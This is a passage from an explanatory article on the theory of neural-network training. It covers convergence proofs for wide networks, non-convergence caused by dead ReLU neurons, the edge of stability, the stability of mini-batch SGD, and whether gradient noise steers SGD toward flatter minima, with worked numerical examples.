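Halving the step size lowers the floor to about 0.0026. Label errors cause a floor here because one weight cannot fit both examples. A model with enough weights could also fit the wrong labels, and its gradient noise would again vanish.

The proven step sizes are conservative. For convex losses under interpolation, *The Power of Interpolation* (2017) proves geometric convergence with η = 1/M when B = 1. The PL bound has an extra factor of α/(2L), which can be tiny, and Bassily and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary. *Aiming towards the minimizers* (2023) compares the theory with training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At η = 0.1, small-batch SGD converged at a rate comparable to full gradient descent's, and the ranges of workable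 step sizes for the two methods differed only by a factor of 20. The paper derives faster rates from other regularity conditions, which need to hold only locally.

### Why very wide networks reach a perfect fit

For a network, the constant α depends on how differently the weights affect the outputs for different examples. Let u be the vector of the network's outputs on the N training examples, y the vector of targets and f = ½‖u − y‖² the squared loss, summed over the examples. Let J be the matrix whose row i is the gradient of output i with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, ∇f = Jᵀ(u − y), so

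‖∇f‖² = (u − y)ᵀ JJᵀ (u − y) ≥ 2λ f,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the N × N matrix H = JJᵀ. The PL inequality thus holds with α = 2λ wherever λ stays above zero. With fewer weights than examples, H always has a zero eigenvalue. With more weights, λ can be positive, and then the weights can change the N outputs in any combination.

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Póczos and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a proof for networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. They set the output weights to random signs, scale the output by 1/√m and train only the first layer. Entry (i, j) of H is then xᵢ·xⱼ times the share of neurons that are active on both inputs. As m grows, the random starting matrix approaches a fixed limit. For inputs of length 1 at an angle φ, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized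 Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the limiting entry as cos φ · (π − φ)/(2π). The diagonal entries are ½. With two examples, the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the limit is 0.5 at an angle of 90°, 0.33 at 60° and 0.035 at 10°. Convergence is slower when inputs are nearly identical because they are hard to fit separately. Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

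The proof must also show that λ stays positive during training, which is where the width comes in:

1. Because of the factor 1/√m, the gradient for one neuron's weights has length at most √(N/m)·‖u − y‖. While λ is at least λ₀/2, the error ‖u − y‖ decays like e^(−λ₀t/2) under gradient flow. One neuron therefore travels a total distance of at most 2√N·‖u(0) − y‖/(λ₀√m).
2. A ReLU neuron changes H only when it switches on or off for some training input. If every neuron stays within a distance of order pλ₀/N² of its start, where p is the allowed probability of failure, few neurons switch and λ stays above λ₀/2.
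3. The starting error is of order √(N/p), so the distance in step 1 is of order N/(λ₀√(mp)). It stays below the limit in step 2 if m is at least of order N⁶/(λ₀⁴p³).

Fast convergence keeps the weights close to their initial values, which in turn keeps convergence fast. Each neuron moves only a distance of order 1/√m and enters the output with a factor of 1/√m, but the m neurons move together, so their contributions can still add up to a change of order 1 in the output.

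The N⁶ factor alone puts the required width at 10¹⁸ neurons for 1,000 examples and about 10²⁸ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. By contrast, Du and colleagues give a practical example of a network with about 100 times as many weights as training examples. Their theorem also concerns full gradients rather than SGD. *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) reduces the width requirement for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks and covers mini-batch SGD.

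*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proves that both gradient descent and SGD can bring a deep ReLU network's training loss below any ε > 0. The width must be at least polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. The number of steps is a similar polynomial times log(1/ε), so convergence is again geometric. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are large and might not apply to practical networks, and they attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the kinks in ReLU.

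Weights also barely move under some other optimisers. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks trained with Adam to satisfy a differential equation. The expected loss again falls geometrically, and the bound on each neuron's total movement shrinks as 1/√m.

In this regime the network is almost linear in its weights, since its output gradients stay nearly constant. The inner product of those gradients for two inputs is called the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018 for infinitely wide networks. H is the matrix of its values on the training set. Training in this regime mostly recombines the random features that the hidden neurons computed at the start, instead of learning new ones. This cannot fully explain deep learning, because Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a follow-up result in which three-layer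 residual networks provably learn functions that no kernel method can learn as efficiently.

### When ReLU networks provably miss the minimum

Two results seem to contradict the wide-network theorems. In *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Jentzen and Riekert (2024) study the true risk, the expected loss on fresh data, of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They prove that the probability that SGD or Adam fails to reach the lowest possible risk tends to one as the width grows. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) extend this to the training loss of deep ReLU networks in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*. Their theorem holds for any sequence of step sizes, including zero and negative ones.

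The cause is dead neurons, which are ReLU neurons whose input is negative for every possible data point. A dead neuron outputs zero and its weights have zero gradient, so SGD, Adam and the other optimisers in the theorem never change them. For example, a neuron max(wx + b, 0) with a single input x between 0 and 1 is dead if b < 0 and w + b < 0. If w and b start as independent standard normal numbers, this has probability 3/8. In a layer of 20 such neurons, at least three are dead with probability 99.3%. Do and colleagues prove that networks with three or more dead neurons in the first hidden layer cannot match the best loss available to the full network, if that best loss is above zero.

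Dead neurons can keep a network from reaching the minimum loss, but the gap can be very small. Suppose the target is x², which a ReLU network can only approximate with straight pieces. With k live neurons, the lowest mean squared error is roughly 1/(180k⁴). A 20-neuron network with eight dead neurons cannot reach the minimum of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but it can still get down to about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Dead neurons of this kind are extremely rare when the inputs are images. With 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1 and the same starting distribution, a neuron is dead on every possible image only if almost all of its weights are negative, which has a probability far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem's count of dead neurons therefore matters only for networks far too wide to build, although a neuron can be dead on all the training images without being dead on every possible image.

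Training can also fail because a network is too deep. If all neurons in one layer are dead, the network's output is the same for every input, and when width is limited, each added layer makes this more likely. Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) prove in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* that sufficiently deep networks fail to reach the lowest true risk with high probability. For a fixed architecture, they prove only that the probability of failure is positive, which they call a rather weak conclusion because it doesn't indicate how large that probability is.

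### How both sets of results can hold

The two sets of theorems cover different cases. Du and colleagues consider a fixed training set and a network wide enough to fit it exactly. Jentzen and Riekert assume that no setting of the weights represents the target exactly, which they note excludes the overparameterised regime. The theorem on training loss likewise assumes that, with probability tending to one as the network grows, the lowest possible loss is above zero. A wide enough ReLU network can fit any labels on a fixed set of distinct inputs, so this assumption can hold for ever wider networks only if the number of examples also grows.

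The networks of Du and colleagues also have dead neurons, but these do no harm. For two inputs at right angles, a quarter of the neurons are inactive on both, yet λ₀ is 0.5 because the other neurons can adjust the two outputs independently. If a perfect fit needs only some of the neurons, losing the rest does not raise the minimum training loss.

The theorems also measure success differently. The wide-network proofs show that the training loss approaches zero, while the non-convergence proofs show that the loss or risk stays above its exact minimum, but not that the gap is large enough to matter in practice. Jentzen and his co-authors stress that SGD may still find local minima almost as good as the global one, and cite proofs of this for simplified networks. SGD can also reach zero training loss without reaching the lowest true risk, since a network can fit its training data perfectly and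 still make errors on new data.

Ordinary image classifiers often have enough weights to fit their training data, so the non-convergence theorem for training loss does not apply to them, but they are far too narrow for the wide-network proofs. Most also use cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, whereas in the squared-loss proofs the weights stay near their initial values. The PL inequality is easy to test on such a network because it involves only the loss and the gradient norm. Bassily and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks satisfied it, but measurements taken during training cover only the weights that SGD visits.

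## What happens at step sizes larger than the theory allows?

When the step size is larger than the convergence proofs allow, gradient descent on a neural network usually still lowers the loss over time, but not at every step. The basic guarantee requires a step size η below 2/L, where L is an upper bound on the curvature everywhere. In practice, the sharpness (the largest curvature at the current weights) rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays close to that value. With small batches, it levels off at a lower value. The step size therefore limits how sharp a region the weights can settle in.

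### The threshold on a quadratic loss

On the parabola f(θ) = ½λθ², which has curvature λ, the gradient is λθ, so each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. If η is between 1/λ and 2/λ, the multiplier is between −1 and 0, and θ jumps back and forth across the minimum in shrinking swings. If η is above 2/λ, the multiplier is below −1 and the swings grow exponentially. A given step size is therefore stable only where the curvature is below 2/η.

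With many weights, the error along each eigenvector of the Hessian evolves separately, so the largest eigenvalue sets the threshold for stability. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1, which puts the threshold at η = 0.1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the two errors by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. At η = 0.11, the multipliers are −1.2 and 0.89, so the error in the sharp direction grows about 9,000-fold in 50 steps, while the error in the flat direction still shrinks.

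### The edge of stability

A neural network's loss is only locally quadratic, and its sharpness changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the full batch at every step. With η = 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose for the rest of training, but never reached the threshold of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening, and nobody has yet explained why it happens.

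With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, as the quadratic model predicts, and after about 215 more steps the oscillations were large enough to make the loss spike. But training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of the run, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but decreased over longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They also found it with other step sizes, architectures and tasks, including a small language model.

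Staying below the threshold would have been very slow. When VGG, a standard image network, was trained on all of CIFAR-10 by gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying stable along that whole path requires a step size below 0.0009, which would need at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, the network reached the same training accuracy in 329 steps.

One exception is cross-entropy loss, with which sharpness typically drops at the end of training because the loss flattens out once the network classifies the examples by a wide margin. Wider networks also sharpen less, which is consistent with the last section's very wide networks, whose weights barely move. But for ordinary networks at practical step sizes, the proofs that rely on smoothness do not apply along the path that training takes.

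### Why the weights do not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, trace the missing restoring force to the third derivatives of the loss. Let S(θ) be the sharpness as a function of the weights, and x the displacement of the weights along the top eigenvector. When the loss is expanded to second order, the displacement changes the gradient only by a term proportional to x, which produces the swings. The next term is ½x²∇S. A step against it moves the weights in the direction that reduces sharpness, whichever side of the valley they are on.

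Let y be the difference between the sharpness and 2/η. Leaving out smaller terms, Damian and colleagues obtain the updates

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²).

Here α = −∇f·∇S is the rate at which ordinary descent on the training loss f raises the sharpness S, and β = ‖∇S‖². While x is small, y grows steadily. Once y is positive, the swings in x grow. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. After it drops below 2/η, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again.

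The two-weight network with output abx and loss ½(1 − ab)² shows the same effect. Gradient flow leaves a² − b² unchanged, whereas a gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − η²r², where r = 1 − ab is the error. On the curve of perfect fits, ab = 1, the sharpness a² + b² equals √((a² − b²)² + 4), so every step with a nonzero error pushes the weights towards flatter minima. Starting from (a, b) = (2, 0.49), gradient flow ends at a minimum with sharpness 4.26, which is above the threshold of 4 for gradient descent with η = 0.5. Under gradient descent, the error starts at 0.02, changes sign at every step and grows to about 0.22 after 24 steps. By then a² − b² has fallen enough to make the nearby minima stable, so the oscillations die out and the weights settle at a sharpness of about 3.7. Sharpness has almost no tendency to rise near this curve (α is almost zero), so it ends below the threshold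 instead of staying close to it.

Damian and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, gradient descent stays close to the path of another algorithm that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. They assume progressive sharpening instead of deriving it, and they allow only one eigenvalue at the threshold. In practice, several eigenvalues often reach it, and the swings along their eigenvectors then interact chaotically.

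### The averaged path

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid the chaos by following only the average of the weights over the swings. The swings themselves average to zero, but the term ½x²∇S does not. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged weights w follow

dw/dt = −η[∇f(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

This smooth path is called the central flow. At the edge of stability, the sharpness stays constant on average, which is possible only if the variance of the swings is σ² = 2α/β. Substituting this value removes the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. When several eigenvalues are at the edge of stability, the same reasoning determines the covariance of the swings.

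The step size η sets both the speed of the central flow and the maximum sharpness, 2/η, allowed along its path. Doubling η doubles the speed but halves the maximum sharpness. Changing the step size can therefore change the trained network as well as the training time.

The central flow also explains the erratic loss. The loss never rises along the averaged path, but the actual weights oscillate around that path, which adds about σ²/η to the average loss when one eigenvalue is at the threshold. In experiments with several architectures, including an image transformer, the flow predicted both the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations, while gradient flow drifted away from the true path. However, the derivation is informal, and its predictions become less accurate at larger step sizes and fail more often with cross-entropy loss. The flow also covers only full-batch training, and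 a version for SGD is still an open problem.

### Which minima can SGD stay at?

Mini-batches make a minimum harder to stay at. Suppose the weights are a small displacement e away from a minimum that fits every example. Example i has a Hessian Hᵢ there, and a batch has the average H_B of its examples' Hessians. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, write SGD near such a minimum as

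eₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH_B)eₜ,

with a new random batch at each step. The noise vanishes at the minimum itself, as the last section showed, but it grows in proportion to the displacement. To find the expected squared length of e after one step, average (I − ηH_B)² over the batches. The result is (I − ηH)² plus η² times the variance of H_B. In 2018 Lei Wu and colleagues derived the corresponding stability condition for batches without repeats:

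λmax[(I − ηH)² + η²(N − B)/(B(N − 1))·Σ] ≤ 1,

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue, N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. H is the Hessian of the training loss, which is the average of the Hᵢ. Σ is the average of the Hᵢ² minus H², so it measures how much the curvature varies between examples. (In the first section, Σ stood for the covariance of gradients.) When B = N the second term disappears and the condition becomes η ≤ 2/λ, with λ the sharpness.

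For a model with one weight, suppose half the examples have curvature 0 and half have curvature 20, with N very large. Then H = 10 and Σ = 200 − 100 = 100, and the condition is

(1 − 10η)² + 100η²/B ≤ 1, or η ≤ 0.2/(1 + 1/B).

The largest stable step size is 0.2 for the full batch, about 0.16 for B = 4 and 0.1 for B = 1. The limit is lower for smaller batches because the curvature differs between examples. If every example had curvature 10, the sharpness would be the same, but the limit would be 0.2 for every batch size. With B = 1 and η above 0.1, each step on an example of curvature 20 moves the weight past the minimum to a point farther away than where it started, and steps on examples of curvature 0 don't move it back.

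The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. If it fails, the expected squared distance can grow in one step when the displacement points in some direction, but with many weights, later steps may turn the displacement toward a more stable direction. Ma and Ying therefore require only that the moments of the displacement stay within a constant multiple of their starting values. They also apply this requirement to higher moments, which lead to bounds on the input gradient, discussed in a later section.

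The average over runs can also grow even when a typical run converges. In the one-weight model with B = 4 and η = 0.17, the expected squared distance grows by 21% per step, but in a typical run the distance is multiplied by about 0.64 per step on a geometric average. The expectation is dominated by rare sequences of high-curvature batches that produce enormous distances. On a real network, one such sequence may push the weights out of the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

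### What settles near 2/η with mini-batches

In SGD training the sharpness itself does not settle at a value that the step size alone predicts. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for another measure of curvature that does. Their candidate, Batch Sharpness, uses the gradient g_B and Hessian H_B of the same batch:

Batch Sharpness = E[g_BᵀH_B g_B] / E‖g_B‖².

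On a quadratic loss, a step on a batch changes that batch's loss by −η‖g_B‖² + ½η²g_BᵀH_B g_B. The average change is negative exactly when Batch Sharpness is below 2/η.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there, whatever the batch size. Ordinary sharpness stopped rising at the same time but at a lower level. Smaller batches gave lower levels in every setting they tried, and above a certain batch size the level approached the full-batch value.

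Changing the settings during training gives stronger evidence than watching the curves flatten. Increasing the step size or reducing the batch size made the loss spike. Batch Sharpness then returned to the new 2/η, and the sharpness fell. The sharpness had been below both the old and new values of 2/η, so it cannot have caused the instability.

Some curvature measures settle at 2/η simply because noise keeps the weights moving. In the one-step formula of McCandlish and colleagues, the expected loss stops changing when the progress η‖G‖² equals the increase ½η²E[g_BᵀHg_B], where G is the full gradient. The ratio E[g_BᵀHg_B]/‖G‖², which uses the full Hessian H in place of H_B, is then 2/η, however flat the minimum. Andreyev and Beneventano found this ratio near 2/η through most of training, including while Batch Sharpness was still rising. A larger step size threw the weights into another region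 only after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η.

The one-weight model shows how Batch Sharpness compares with the stability condition.

| Batch size | Sharpness | Batch Sharpness | 2 / Batch Sharpness | Largest stable η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 0.143 | 0.160 |
| 16 | 10 | 11.2 | 0.179 | 0.188 |
| Full | 10 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The last two columns are close but not equal. Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that SGD is unstable once Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a margin proportional to η. In this model that margin cannot be small. With B = 4 and η = 0.15, Batch Sharpness is 14 and 2/η is 13.3, yet the expected squared distance still shrinks by 19% per step. The measurements therefore support Batch Sharpness better than the theorem does, but they cover only image classification with plain SGD.

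Why does the ordinary sharpness settle lower? Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, add gradient noise to the two updates of Damian and colleagues. For the sharpness to be steady, the average of x² must still be 2α/β. But noise now adds η²σᵤ² to x² at every step, where σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector. The swings can stay the same size only if the multiplier 1 + ηy is slightly below 1, so y must be negative. Solving for it gives

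sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσᵤ²/(4α).

Since σᵤ² is roughly proportional to 1/B, the gap should double when the batch size halves. Liao and colleagues tested this with a tanh network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where the threshold is 200. The sharpness settled at 207.8 for the full batch, 207.4 for B = 1,000 and 190.8 for B = 50. In a convolutional network, it settled at about 202 for the full batch and 131 for B = 50.

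On the tanh network, the gap below the full-batch value shrank as B^(−1.27), somewhat faster than the predicted 1/B. Sampling without repeats makes the noise variance proportional to 1/B − 1/N, but over these batch sizes that changes the predicted exponent only from −1 to about −1.07. Liao and colleagues tested only how the gap varies with B, not its absolute size, because the formula is sensitive to how α is measured. Andreyev and Beneventano compared more architectures and step sizes and found no power law that held across them.

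The two papers also differ on the cause. Liao and colleagues' formula depends only on the variance of the gradient noise, so artificial noise of the same variance should lower the sharpness just as much. Andreyev and Beneventano tested this by adding Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients, either equal in all directions or matched to SGD's noise in each weight separately. Neither kind brought the sharpness below 2/η. Randomly reweighting the examples did, and it also changes the Hessian from step to step, as real batches do. This suggests that differences between the examples' Hessians, the Σ of the stability condition, are at least part of the explanation.

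### Lowering the step size late in training

Most training schedules reduce the step size towards the end, which raises the limit 2/η and allows sharpening to resume. In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately started to climb and stopped only when it reached the new limit of 300. With mini-batches the sharpness rises too, but Andreyev and Beneventano found that it ended lower than in runs that had used the small step size from the start. The final sharpness therefore depends on the whole schedule.

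A smaller step size also lowers the noise floor, which is roughly proportional to η/B. In the earlier parabola with L = 10, σ² = 1 and B = 1, cutting η from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the mean squared gradient from 0.053 to 0.005. The loss often falls quickly after such a cut because the weights move from the valley's walls to its bottom. They may be moving toward a sharper region, so a sudden drop in loss does not mean that they have reached a flatter one.

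The swings in sharp directions die out within a few multiples of 1/(ηλ) steps, while sharpening continues as long as the weights keep moving, so a short decay might remove most of the noise and leave little time for sharpening. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, offer indirect support from language models. For a model with 60 million parameters, a decay over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss. A decay over the last 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the model that lost the least of its original ability when they fine-tuned it on computer code. Such forgetting should be milder at flatter weights, but it is not a measurement of sharpness, and the optimiser was AdamW, a variant of Adam, rather than SGD.

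### Stable minima that SGD may never find

The stability condition rules out some minima but does not determine which of the remaining ones a run reaches. That depends on the starting weights and the path. In the two-weight network with η = 0.5, every point on the curve ab = 1 with sharpness below 4 is stable. Gradient descent that starts close to one of these points stays near it instead of moving to the flattest minimum at (1, 1).

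For some models, the condition does not distinguish between minima. A linear model trained with squared loss on the single example x = (1, 0.5) has the Hessian xxᵀ for all weights. Its sharpness is therefore 1.25 everywhere, so any step size below 1.6 is stable at every perfect fit. The weights (4, 2) and (0, 10) both meet the condition at these step sizes, although they are not equally robust.

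## Does gradient noise lead SGD to flatter minima?

Gradient noise can move SGD towards flatter or sharper minima, depending on how the noise is distributed. The stability condition from the last section only rules out minima that are too sharp for the step size. A stronger claim is that noise also pushes the weights towards the flatter of the remaining minima. Theorists have proved a version of this for SGD with randomly altered labels. For ordinary SGD, the evidence is mostly correlational. Its gradient noise also vanishes once the network fits the training data perfectly, so the noise can no longer move the weights.

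### Large batches and sharp minima

The claim became popular through an experiment on batch size. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. They then searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss. The box let each weight w change by 0.001(|w| + 1). Their sharpness measure is the rise in loss, as a percentage of one plus the original loss. Four of the networks gave these averages over five runs:

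| Network and data | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% / 97.8% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% / 59.5% | 1.4 / 311 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% / 87.3% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% / 57.8% | 12.8 / 422 |

In all six networks, the large batch gave lower test accuracy and a solution that was 9 to 220 times sharper. Keskar and colleagues proposed that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp basins, and that large-batch gradients have too little noise to do this.

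The runs show only a loose correlation between higher sharpness and lower accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while on CIFAR-100 sharpness rose 33-fold and accuracy fell by 5.3 points. The main runs used Adam, although large-batch runs with SGD gave similar results.

### The ratio of step size to batch size

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, argued that the batch size matters only through the ratio η/B. Let C be the covariance matrix of single-example gradients. The noise in a reasonably large batch is roughly Gaussian with covariance C/B, so an SGD step is

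θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) + (η/√B) ξₜ,

where ξₜ is random with covariance C. Now treat each step as a stretch of time dt = η. The gradient term becomes −∇L dt, and the noise has covariance η²C/B = (η/B)C dt. For short steps this gives the stochastic differential equation (SDE)

dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/B) C^(1/2) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over a time dt has variance dt. The step size and batch size appear only as η/B. Doubling both leaves the equation unchanged, and SGD then covers the same time in half as many steps.

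To connect the ratio with flatness, Jastrzębski and colleagues assume that the loss is quadratic near the minimum, that it is zero at the bottom, and that C equals the Hessian H. Along an eigenvector with curvature h, the pull of the gradient reduces the variance v of the weights at a rate 2hv, while noise adds to it at a rate (η/B)h. The two balance at v = η/(2B), whatever the curvature. Adding up the average loss ½hv over all directions gives

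average loss = (η/4B) tr H,

where the trace, tr H, is the sum of the eigenvalues and serves as another measure of sharpness. If two runs end with the same average loss, the one with the higher η/B must therefore be at a flatter minimum. This relation doesn't explain how it got there.

A simpler case allows a comparison between minima. Suppose the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction. After a very long time, the probability of finding the weights at θ is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), where the "temperature" T is ησ²/(2B). (The exponent printed in the paper has a different constant, which does not affect the argument.) For a model with one weight, the odds of being at the flatter of two minima are approximately

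√(h_sharp/h_flat) · exp(−(L_flat − L_sharp)/T).

Suppose the sharp minimum has curvature 100 and loss 0, and the flat one has curvature 1 and loss 0.01. At T = 0.001, SGD is about 2,200 times as likely to be in the sharp minimum as in the flat one. At T = 0.01, the flat minimum is 3.7 times as likely, so a tenfold increase in η/B reverses the outcome. If both minima had the same loss, the flat one would be 10 times as likely at every temperature, and η/B would make no difference. SGD can also take exponentially long to reach these odds, and Jastrzębski and colleagues consider the assumptions too restrictive for practical training.

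Their experiments support the role of η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size. A VGG network on CIFAR-10 had similar learning curves with η = 0.001 and B = 128 as with η = 0.005 and B = 640. In four-layer networks trained on small images of clothing, a higher η/B was associated with a lower largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and better accuracy on held-out data. But the simple link between the ratio and curvature depends on the assumption that the gradient covariance C equals the Hessian H. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, tested this link numerically and found that it may not hold when C and H differ, because the two then matter separately.

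### Where the stochastic differential equation fails

The SDE describes SGD badly when steps are large. With noise variance h/B along an eigenvector, as above, the variance of the parameters in that direction settles at η/(B(2 − ηh)) under actual SGD steps, while the SDE gives η/(2B). The SGD variance is twice the SDE's value at ηh = 1 and grows without limit as ηh approaches 2. The SDE has no such threshold, so it can't reproduce the edge of stability.

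The SDE also treats each batch as an independent draw, but most training code shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch (one pass over the training set). The batch gradients in an epoch then add up to a multiple of the full gradient, apart from the effect of weight changes during the epoch, so most of the noise cancels.

Near a perfect fit, the SDE still holds for small steps, but its noise term disappears. With squared loss, C is zero at a perfect fit but H is not, so C = H cannot hold at zero loss.

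### Finite steps as a penalty on gradients

Another account starts from the length of the steps. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, plus smaller terms, because the gradient changes along the way. A gradient descent step moves them by −η∇L only. The difference, ½η²H∇L, is η times the gradient of (η/4)‖∇L‖². To this order, gradient descent therefore follows gradient flow on the modified loss

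L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

Barrett and Dherin introduced this result in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020). The added term is zero at every minimum, so it can affect the path to a minimum but doesn't rank the minima.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the argument to an epoch of m = N/B batches with gradients g₁, …, gₘ. Each step changes the gradients of all later batches. Averaged over every possible order, each pair of different batches occurs equally often either way round, but no batch ever follows itself. Because these self-terms are missing, the average weights after an epoch follow gradient flow on

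L + (η/4) · (1/m) Σ‖gₖ‖² = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4) · (1/m) Σ‖gₖ − ∇L‖².

The last term penalises the variance of the batch gradients. For small batches it is roughly proportional to η/B, so this analysis gives the same ratio without using the SDE.

The two-weight network with output abx shows how this term can favour flatness. Suppose B = 1, every example has x = 1, and half the targets are 1 + s and the other half 1 − s. The average loss is lowest wherever ab = 1. Single-example gradients there have squared length s²(a² + b²), which is s² times the sharpness, so the variance term is smallest at (1, 1), the flattest minimum. If s = 0, the network fits every target and the term is zero at all the minima. Smith and colleagues note that the modified loss and the original have the same global minima whenever a model can interpolate the data.

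When Smith and colleagues added the penalty explicitly while training with a small step size, test accuracy matched that of runs with larger steps. That is good evidence that such a penalty helps, but the derivation covers only small values of mη. With 50,000 examples, B = 128 and η = 0.1, mη is about 39. Smith and colleagues call their assumption an extreme approximation, and their result describes the average over batch orders rather than a single run. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) analyses individual steps instead and finds another effect, which pushes the gradient at each step to align with the previous one.

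### A proof for noisy labels

The proof of a drift towards flatness concerns a variant of SGD whose noise never vanishes. In 2021, Damian, Ma and Lee, in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, analysed SGD that adds a fresh random error of +σ or −σ to every target in the batch at each step. The argument has three parts:

1. At a perfect fit, the altered targets still produce gradients, so the weights keep fluctuating. Along an eigenvector with curvature h, the variance of the fluctuation settles at ρ/(2 − ηh), where ρ = ησ²/B.
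2. A displacement x along that eigenvector changes the gradient by ½x²∇h, the same third-derivative term that limits sharpness at the edge of stability. There the swings persist because the weights are close to instability, whereas label noise sustains them at any step size.
3. Summed over the eigenvectors, these terms make the weights follow gradient descent on L + ρR, where R is the sum of −log(1 − ηh/2)/(2η) over all eigenvalues h.

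For small step sizes, R is a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. Larger steps penalise high curvature more heavily. At η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 1 adds 0.26 to R, while an eigenvalue of 19, just below the stability limit of 20, adds 15.0 instead of the 4.75 given by the small-step formula.

In the two-weight network with x = 1 and batches of one example, each step still multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r is now the error against the altered target. The average of r² is at least σ², so the difference between a² and b² keeps shrinking even when the network fits the true targets. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the difference typically halves within about 280 steps. Starting from (3, 1/3), the sharpness of the nearby minima falls from 9.1 towards 2, its lowest possible value.

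The theorem assumes that the weights start close to a perfect fit, η is below the stability limit, and the network's outputs vary smoothly with the weights. Label-noise SGD then comes close to an approximate stationary point of the regularised loss in a polynomial number of steps. This point may not be the flattest minimum.

Damian and colleagues tested the prediction with a residual network on CIFAR-10, starting from two sets of weights that fitted the training set but had test accuracies of 76% and 48%. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at both. When 20% of the labels were randomly flipped, the trace of the Hessian fell. Test accuracy rose from 76% to the level ordinary SGD reaches from random weights, and from 48% to within a percentage point of that level. Larger step sizes strengthened the effect.

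The proof doesn't apply to ordinary SGD because the covariance of its noise can vary from point to point. The drift then may not decrease any fixed quantity, and the paper constructs an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever.

### A sharpness measure that ignores rescaling

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection to using flatness to explain a network's behaviour. Rescaling the weights can make a minimum much sharper without changing any output, as when moving along the curve ab = 1 in the two-weight network.

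*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) therefore measures sharpness by tr(G⁻¹H). G is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each change in the weights alters the model's predicted probabilities. Rescaling changes G and H in matching ways, so the trace stays the same. The paper's experiments use only the diagonals of G and H, which makes the invariance approximate.

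With B = 128 and a single random seed, they obtained these results after 20 epochs on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10:

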